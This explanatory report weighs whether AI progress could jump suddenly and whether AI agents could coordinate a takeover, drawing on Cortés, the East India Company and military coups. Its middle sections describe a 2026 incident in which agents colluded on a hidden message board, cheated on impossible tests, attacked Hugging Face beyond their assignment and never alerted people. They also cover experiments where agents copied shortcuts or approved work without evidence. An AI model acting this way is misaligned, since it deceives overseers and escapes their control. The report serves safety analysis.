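Developers have a better chance of correcting AI agents in time if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, because they can learn from today's systems roughly what to expect next. A system decades ahead of its predecessor could have abilities that nobody had prepared for.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looks for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers first collected inventions that might have caused one, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They then chose measures that each invention should have affected, such as the pounds of cotton a person could clean in a day, and compared each new data point with the earlier trend.

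*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds that 20 contained at least one jump worth ten years or more of earlier progress. Those 20 trends had 88 such jumps in all, but the researchers judged that only 20 clearly broke with the past. In 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, at least one of these clear jumps was worth a century or more of earlier progress. The paper traces these large jumps to ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War.

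The researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, so they treat the 32 percent as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. This kind of selection can greatly inflate a figure. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and researchers hear about all of those but only a tenth of the other 950. About 34 percent of the trends they hear about will contain a large jump, although only 5 percent of all trends do.

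Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. In one calculation, he supposed that only a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which lowers the figure to 8 percent. The chance in any decade is much lower, at about 1 percent, since Grace reports about one large, clear jump per thousand years of an average trend. Even so, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

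Smooth progress in one respect can cause a jump in another. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years before the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Aircraft were improving more quickly, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The first aircraft to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

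An AI agent could face a similar threshold if it were good at planning and persuasion but couldn't yet work unsupervised for more than a day. A small gain in endurance would then make its other abilities far more useful. Developers could foresee this if they measured each ability separately, just as anyone tracking aircraft range could have foreseen the new Atlantic record.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Counting the less clear jumps, the 16 trends in single features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. AI developers compete to sell useful systems, so usefulness may rise more smoothly than any one skill.

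The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed growth to keep accelerating. The survey included only two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. But the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

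### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AGI. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually.

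Even if AI capability grows smoothly with computing power, it could grow quickly in calendar time. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of capability, and that the first increase takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capability would rise in equal steps, but the first six would take less than two years.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind need to assume that AI capability grows smoothly because they test their safety methods on existing systems and plan only for abilities that could plausibly arise in the next few increases in scale. They accept that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

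They also recount older arguments for a threshold near human level. In 1959, Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many. Recent experience counts against this, since companies have sold language models for years while they were well below expert level at most work. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that AI would become much more valuable as it neared human level, and so would attract more money. Capability might then rise very quickly, but this would not contradict DeepMind's assumption if spending had jumped too.

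AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect value for money to rise smoothly even when a technology has a threshold. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern. Their explosive power per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The argument is less reassuring about seizures of power, because a group whose strength rises smoothly can still pass the point at which it would win.

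Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, had earlier argued in an online discussion that the chance of a large discontinuity in AI near human level was perhaps 5 percent or less, leaving aside doubts about his own reasoning. He saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and he thought researchers had probably made many of the easy gains already, after about sixty years of work. He also argued that a jump specifically near human level is less likely than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

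### Recent scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, which makes it useful for comparing models from different years. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the models that set a record on the index:

| Model | Release | Score | Points per year since previous row |
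|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |

OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 6.64 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 84 days (0.23 years) earlier. Since the record had been rising by about 3 points a year, AI Impacts' formula gives:

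(6.64 ÷ 3) − 0.23 ≈ 2 years

Epoch's own rate for models without this kind of reasoning, calculated with some later models included, is 6 points a year. At that rate, the jump shrinks to 0.9 years. At the slower rate, the jump would be only about 2.4 years even if o1-mini's score were 138, the top of Epoch's 90 percent interval of 133 to 138. A ten-year jump at the slower rate would have required a score of about 161 in September 2024, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

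The change in slope mattered more than the jump. Epoch finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the new rate at about 15 points a year. The record rose 26 points in the 21 months after o1-mini, which would have taken almost nine years at the old rate of 3 points a year. Forecasts based on the old trend would have been badly wrong, even though no single release was a ten-year jump. Grace noticed a similar connection in older technologies, where progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump.

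The newest models appear to be slightly ahead of the present trend. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the record at 174. If the top score rose 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's, it would not reach 174 until about April 2027. Some of the difference may come from revisions to the index, since Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's table.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

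In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that time horizons measured above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. By then, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Once a model can do nearly every task in a set, its estimated horizon depends on the few it still fails, so one more success can change the estimate greatly. METR's measure could therefore miss a jump or a slowdown among the newest models.

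Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, have risen much more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve all of the puzzles. Its March 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April, gave a best score of 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

Astra's score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a different harness, using OpenAI's tools for managing what the model remembers, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day. Comparing this score with the March score would overstate the model's improvement. AI Impacts could not call even the rise to 62.7 percent a robust discontinuity, because the test was too new to have an established trend.

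### Why averages look smoother than single tests

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out five and a half months apart. In that time, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 30 percent, but Opus 5 scored only 6.6 points above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index. That gain almost exactly matches a trend of 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra had a large lead on one test, but on another broad index it scored 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

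An average can rise smoothly even if the score on every test in it jumps. Suppose an index averages 50 tests, and the score on each test goes from 0 to 100 in a single release. If each new model passes one more test than the last, the average rises steadily by 2 points per release. If one model passes ten more tests, the average jumps by 20 points. A smooth average is therefore some evidence that no single advance has suddenly improved most skills, but it can hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

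When a task has many steps, small improvements at each step tend to produce jumps in how often a model completes the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it finishes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time.

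In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether AI capability grows smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and much larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, progress looked much smoother.

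Giving partial credit can help researchers forecast an ability before it appears. But the jump in complete successes can matter, because a cyberattack that gets 19 of its 20 steps right may do no damage.

### The nuclear pile

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued against relying on weaker precursors for warning, using the first nuclear reactor as an example. He said a precursor that could almost sustain a chain reaction did exist, but only an hour earlier.

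A simple formula explains why the last step mattered so much. If each neutron in the pile produces *k* new ones on average, and *k* is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to this many in total:

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once *k* reaches 1, the formula gives no limit. Raising *k* from 0.900 to 0.901 increases the total from 10 to about 10.1, but raising it from 0.999 to 1 changes a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself.

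The physicists who built the pile nevertheless predicted when it would become critical by measuring the neutrons as they added material. They could do this because they understood the reaction and knew which quantity to follow. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of *k*, so a sharp threshold in AI might be harder to predict.

The comparison also assumes that AI has such a threshold. AI Impacts observes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough and for long enough to dominate the world. To expect a chain reaction in AI, we would need evidence that each improvement produces enough further improvement to keep the process going.

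### The evolution of human intelligence

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans have built cities and reactors. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can make a huge range of abilities possible. Evolution selected early humans for tasks such as making stone tools and outwitting one another, and much the same brains later proved capable of nuclear physics. If a small change to an AI design could have a similar effect, developers might come across it suddenly.

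Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting animals for skill with technology. A trait can change very quickly when selection starts to favour it after long neglect. AI developers, by contrast, have worked for years to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to have overlooked an easy way to make them vastly more useful.

AI Impacts adds that humans may have succeeded more through groups than through individual intelligence. With language, people could pass on what they learned, so each generation began with more knowledge than the last. Most of our technological progress came in the past 10,000 years, too short a time for brains to have changed much. This weakens the claim that better brains alone caused the leap, but it doesn't rule out sudden progress. Evolution may have crossed a threshold when our ancestors became able to accumulate culture, and AI agents that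 could share discoveries far better than people might cross another.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's reply assumed too much, because aiming at usefulness doesn't guarantee that developers will find a series of designs whose usefulness rises gradually. So far, they have found such a series. Epoch's table includes more than a hundred language models at many levels of ability, and weaker ones were useful enough to sell. This is better evidence about AI than a comparison with chimpanzees, though it is less informative about a kind of AI design that nobody has tried.

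### AI systems that do AI research

AI could provide the feedback loop that the nuclear comparison requires if each new system helped researchers build a better one. Shah and colleagues describe two possible results, which economists have called "foom" and "fizzle". In foom, an improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research that AI then produces, while in fizzle the resulting improvement is less than proportional.

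For example, suppose AI's first contribution improves AI software by 10 percent. If each improvement leads to another that is 1.2 times as large, the next ones are 12 percent, 14.4 percent and 17.3 percent, and progress keeps accelerating. If each leads to another that is 0.8 times as large, the next ones are 8 percent, 6.4 percent and 5.1 percent, and the total improvement levels off at about 63 percent, compounded.

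Even a powerful feedback loop might not show up as a sudden jump in capability. If AI doubled the speed of research and the Epoch index rose in proportion, the index would gain 28 points in a year and finish only one year ahead of its present trend. Research would have to go eleven times as fast for the index to get ten years ahead within one year. The gain might also be spread over dozens of releases, none of them a large jump. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that society might experience a series of transformative changes instead of a single step.

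Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, which they round down). The efficiency gains come mostly from many small improvements, not a few breakthroughs. AI that did research could speed up this growth, perhaps until it was faster than exponential. They expect some limit to slow growth eventually, but say nobody yet knows when.

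Developers report that AI already does much of their work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but people still chose the research priorities.

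Independent evidence is more mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, but they suggest that agents can write most of the code without producing sound research.

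The Epoch index also shows little sign of a feedback loop so far. It rose by about 15 points a year both before and after the release of GPT-5, even as AI took over much more of the coding. The higher scores since June 2026 might be an early sign of acceleration, but the record is only months ahead of the trend. AI may also have replaced human effort that would otherwise have become less productive, in which case its help would have kept the index rising at the same rate without speeding it up.

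The time experiments take could limit how much better researchers speed up progress. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that choose which ideas to test. More intelligent agents chose better ideas, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in a purely digital one. These figures follow partly from the simulation's assumptions, so they don't measure real research.

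AI research falls between those two cases. An agent can test a change to a program in seconds, but training a large model takes weeks or months and ties up expensive chips. Better agents could save time by learning more from small experiments. But if small experiments predicted poorly how large models behave, the agents would still have to wait for the large training runs.

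## Whether a capable minority could coordinate a seizure

Even if AI capability grows smoothly, a group of agents could take power in one move if its members could act together. Small groups of people have seized power this way before, usually with help from some of those they went on to rule.

### Cortés and Pizarro

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru to argue that a group does not need more power than everyone else combined to take over. He warns that he is not a historian and that the conquests prove nothing about AI.

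Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, in a region where the Aztecs ruled millions of people. That November he entered their capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, and within about a week he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out the following summer and killed hundreds of them. Cortés took the city only in August 1521, after a long siege.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby, but he came into the town square with a few thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and the Spaniards captured him that afternoon. He kept giving orders from captivity, and his generals did not attack for months.

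Both captures were sudden, but the wider conquests were gradual. Spain had been building colonies in the Caribbean for more than 25 years before Cortés sailed, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

Disease helped the Spanish conquer Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, between the expulsion of the Spanish and their siege of the city, and killed Moctezuma's successor along with a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and his sons' war over the throne was only just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies by citing Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Afonso did not benefit from disease in this way, so Kokotajlo thinks disease contributed to the Spanish victories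 but was not the main cause. But a port is much easier to hold from the sea than an inland empire, so Afonso's success only partly answers the objection.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the story that a few hundred men defeated an empire. The people of Tlaxcala and other cities had their own reasons to destroy the Aztecs, and they supplied most of Cortés's army. If 900 Spaniards and 50,000 allies (a low estimate) besieged Tenochtitlan, fewer than 2 percent of the attackers were Spanish. The Spanish accounts are also unreliable. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that they recast the conquest as a just war and infantilized the native population, and the writers had little reason to share the credit with their allies.

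In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that his overall opinion hadn't changed after he read more history. The conquistadors' allies fit his argument if a small group can win by leading one part of a population against another. Governments or companies might similarly help AI agents against a rival, believing that they themselves would stay in charge afterwards.

The conquerors didn't need to stay united to prevent the Incas from recovering their empire. Pizarro's side fought a civil war with his former partner, Diego de Almagro, and executed him in 1538. Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro three years later.

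### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company is a closer parallel to agents that gain influence by working and trading. It had traded in Bengal since the 1630s, and many local merchants and bankers profited from it. In 1756 Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj-ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta, partly because the Company had strengthened its fortifications without his permission. He had recognized the danger and acted on it, but the Company sent troops from Madras and retook the town within months.

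At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive's force of about 3,000, most of them Indian soldiers, defeated the nawab of Bengal's army of perhaps 50,000 in a single day. Most of the nawab's army never fought. One of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back in return for the throne, and the richest banking family in Bengal supported the plot.

Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company enormous sums. The Company replaced him in 1760 and restored him in 1763. It defeated a wider alliance at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where at least 20 million people lived. In return the Company promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year, so even this step took the form of a legal agreement.

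The East India Company's trade in India grew for more than a century before the Company won the decisive battle, at Plassey in 1757, in a single day. It then took another eight years to move from influence to rule. At the time, the battle could have looked like just another change of nawab.

Bengal is a difficult case for people who expect trade to keep AI agents peaceful. Trade paid for the Company's soldiers and gave it local allies who wanted a different ruler. War put a profitable business at risk, as Salib and Goldstein's argument would suggest, but the chance to control Bengal's government and taxes was worth more. The Company had an advantage that AI agents might lack, because its headquarters were in London, where no nawab could reach them, while AI agents would at first depend on data centres that governments could shut down.

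### What officers expect in a coup

In a military coup, a few plotters take over a state that is much stronger than they are. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains this as a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war within the army, so they try to guess what the others will do. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they so often seize the broadcasting station first.

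Suppose an officer prefers the existing government. Supporting it is worth 10 to him if it survives, supporting the coup is worth 6 if the coup succeeds, and backing the loser is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, he does better by joining it when:

6*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 62.5 percent. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 60 to 65 percent therefore makes him change sides, even though his opinion of the plotters hasn't changed. If most officers reason this way, a widespread belief that the coup will succeed makes it succeed. In Ghana in 1967, junior officers with about 120 men took the radio station in Accra and announced that the government had fallen. Their coup collapsed the same day, but it came surprisingly close to success for such a small force.

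Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. About half succeeded. The success rate was roughly two-thirds for attempts led by the most senior officers, about 40 percent for those led by middle-ranking officers, and less than a third for those from the lowest ranks. Senior officers can shape expectations through ordinary orders and meetings, without capturing a radio station. Plotters may take years to reach such posts, but the seizure itself usually takes hours or days.

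AI agents that ran an army's communications would have some of the advantage its generals have, because they could influence what every unit believed about the others. However, soldiers and officials often obey a new junta because they are used to obeying whoever holds the capital. They might not obey a group of AI agents out of the same habit, and the agents would then need human front men or enough machines to do without human obedience.

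### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Conquerors and coup plotters could talk in private and trust one another to some degree. The best evidence on whether AI agents can do the same comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. Investigators from METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board over about five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

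The board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible exercise. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the time the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them soon joined it.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after a case of impersonation. Agents also overwrote one another's work and argued about it. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

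The agents' apparent aim was to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its exercises are impossible, and most of the agents on the board seem to have had one of those. They had found a way to cheat within hours, but they believed an automated scorer would catch them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they feared. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. Many agents gave several:

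| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were not seeking power over people, and in an interview published as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said they barely thought about humans. But they also collected access and tools because these might be useful to the group later, as agents planning a seizure would. Cotra considers their motives significantly closer to takeover motives than anything seen six months earlier. Many knew the attack was outside their assignment, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

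Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Most of the volunteers had little time left or already expected to fail, so they gave up less than it might seem. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments backed out of a riskier version when its turn came. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain much of this behaviour. If so, developers might be able to make agents less cooperative by changing their training.

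The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had previously thought that a conspiracy among AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them informed on the others. He withdrew that view after the incident. The investigators found only three to six agents that even considered alerting people, and none of them did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so was:

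0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

Either the chance that an agent would report was far below 1 percent, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Both are plausible. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most shared the same weights, and they had similar instructions. Some agents also saw no way to contact a person. An easy way to report problems might have led an agent to inform on the others, but nobody has rerun the incident with such a channel in place.

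The group was powerful only as long as OpenAI's computers kept it running. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. The attack then faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A serious attempt to take power would have to survive this kind of interruption. The agents' knowledge remained in their messages, though. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found these messages on 19 July and used them to finish a project the first group had failed to complete.

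The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although it was one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited their questions. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which matters most for a seizure of power.

A second case suggests that such cooperation isn't limited to hacking exercises. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on timed research questions and shared answers with each other. The researchers could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so the motives are less certain. Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI's staff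 found out.

### Experiments on collusion

Experiments can separate the causes mixed together in these incidents. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave agents programming exercises with a defective automated test, told them not to get around it, and let them report the fault instead. According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), 94 percent of agents that saw a colleague's shortcut accepted in one experiment broke the rule, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 percent over successive rounds after Vaid planted one violation.

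These agents were copying a colleague, which takes much less coordination than a shared plan. The results also give some reason to think that a mixed population would be harder to corrupt. Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a successful shortcut in 84 trials, and the model spotted the faulty test every time. Warnings from agents that obeyed the rules limited the spread of cheating. The study is a preprint that covers six models, and most of its experiments began with a planted violation.

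Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, of Stanford and Georgia Tech, tested whether pairs of agents would start breaking a rule without such a push. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes their preprint. Each pair worked through ten tasks and checked each other's answers, and both agents earned points when a verdict was correct. The rules allowed an agent to approve an answer only after seeing the complete work log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per round, so an honest pair had to reject everything and earn nothing.

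Across ten models, the pairs colluded in 66 percent of all rounds and at least once in 94 percent of the ten-task series. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash usually agreed openly to collude, while those running on Claude Opus 4.6 usually made the same decision without discussing it. Agents with similar training might therefore act together even if developers blocked all communication between them. However, the answers were correct 85 to 94 percent of the time, so agents that broke the rule were mostly approving good work without the required evidence. An agent that would commit this mild offence might still refuse to help overthrow a government.

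A peer-reviewed experiment suggests that a few determined agents can shift a whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet groups of up to 200 settled on a single name. A minority that always chose a different name could then overturn the convention, although the size it needed varied widely between models. A rebellion would carry serious risks that switching names did not.

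Agents don't always help one another. Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that there was both price-fixing and sabotage in an Anthropic experiment on how well agents work together.

### Agreements among superintelligences

In a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky rejects some people's hope that superintelligences would stop one that went rogue to protect a legal order that served them all. He expects superintelligences to negotiate nearly Pareto-efficient agreements, in which hardly any change could benefit one of them without harming another. If none of them cared about people, they would do better collectively by taking the Earth and its sunlight than by leaving both to us. He thinks they could coordinate the details and divide the gains fairly, and would not hold back out of a human fear of breaking the law.

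Private information can prevent efficient agreements, and intelligence alone doesn't remove this obstacle. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and either might value it more, no voluntary way of bargaining can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. Each side has a reason to misstate its valuation.

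Suppose one agent owns a data centre that another might buy, and each agent's valuation of it is secret and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible rule, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. They trade 28 percent of the time, although both could gain from a trade 50 percent of the time. But the trades they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84 percent of the possible gains. Secrecy would therefore make agreements among superintelligences imperfect, but it might not prevent a very profitable one.

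Superintelligences might also overcome the problem by letting one another inspect their code and weights. That would work only if they could tell from the weights what an agent wanted, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. Rival developers also guard their weights as trade secrets, so agents from different companies would find it harder to prove anything to each other. Agents with different goals would also dispute how to divide the gains. These divisions have barely been tested so far, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from one company and wanted nearly the same thing. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, but these reports don't show that agents from rival companies have conspired.

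The drop in activity on the German wiki suggests that monitoring could keep agents from coordinating if people noticed their messages early. But OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, two months before the attack. There are also too many messages for people to read without AI systems, and Cotra worries that future monitors might collude with the agents they watch.

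Current evidence supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's. Agents that share a model, a problem and a way to communicate can organize quickly, even when their developers intend to keep them apart. Whether much more capable agents with conflicting goals would do the same is still a matter of theory.

Yudkowsky's conclusion also assumes that nobody knows how to align any of the superintelligences. If even one powerful agent cared about people, an efficient agreement would have to take its wishes into account. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the other agents would give up very little by sparing it, and the agent that cared could offer them something they valued more in return. People might then survive a seizure of power, though they would depend on the agent that bargained for them.

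## Whether a gradual transition leaves room to correct mistakes

People who expect a gradual transition usually expect to correct mistakes along the way, by seeing weaker agents misbehave, working out why, and fixing the fault before anyone builds stronger ones. Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He defends this at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, mostly with examples from war and space exploration.

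### The Maginot Line

In 1929 France began to build the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts against a German invasion. The forts did not cover the Ardennes, a hilly forest. French planners expected the forest to delay an invader for at least three days and probably a week, long enough for French troops to get there. In May 1940 the German army crossed it faster than that, while German aircraft kept French bombers away, and France fell within weeks.

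The Germans arrived one battalion after another, so the invasion was physically continuous. France could lose a skirmish and carry on, but it got no second attempt at preparing its defenses, because forts take years to build and the Germans crossed the forest in days. Yudkowsky compares this to a new shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but fails for good when its money runs out.

A commenter corrected the history, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux. The French built the Maginot Line to push the Germans into Belgium, where the French army could fight them in one decisive battle instead of another long war of attrition. The Line did this, but France lost because its army lost the battle and its leaders had not expected Germany to occupy the country afterwards.

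The commenter didn't think this weakened Yudkowsky's argument. If anything, it adds a further warning, because the forts worked as intended and the larger plan still failed. But France could have learned that lesson before the war, at no risk, from French war games which suggested that the Germans might come through the Ardennes. The high command disregarded those war games.

Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one chance, and it won. So we can't infer how likely an attempt is to succeed from the fact that there is only one.

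A third commenter wondered whether people would have more time to respond to AI than France had to respond to the Germans, perhaps enough to ban the training of new models in the middle of a crisis. That depends on how long a repair takes compared with how long the danger takes to grow. If a repair takes eight months and the first clear warning comes twelve months before agents could seize power, people could make one repair but not two. With only six months' warning, they couldn't finish one.

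A mistake can also destroy the means of correcting it. In November 1982, engineers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact, so they couldn't send a repair. Developers similarly rely on retraining AI agents and switching them off, so the most dangerous faults are those that lead an agent to resist these corrections.

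### What "one-shot" adds

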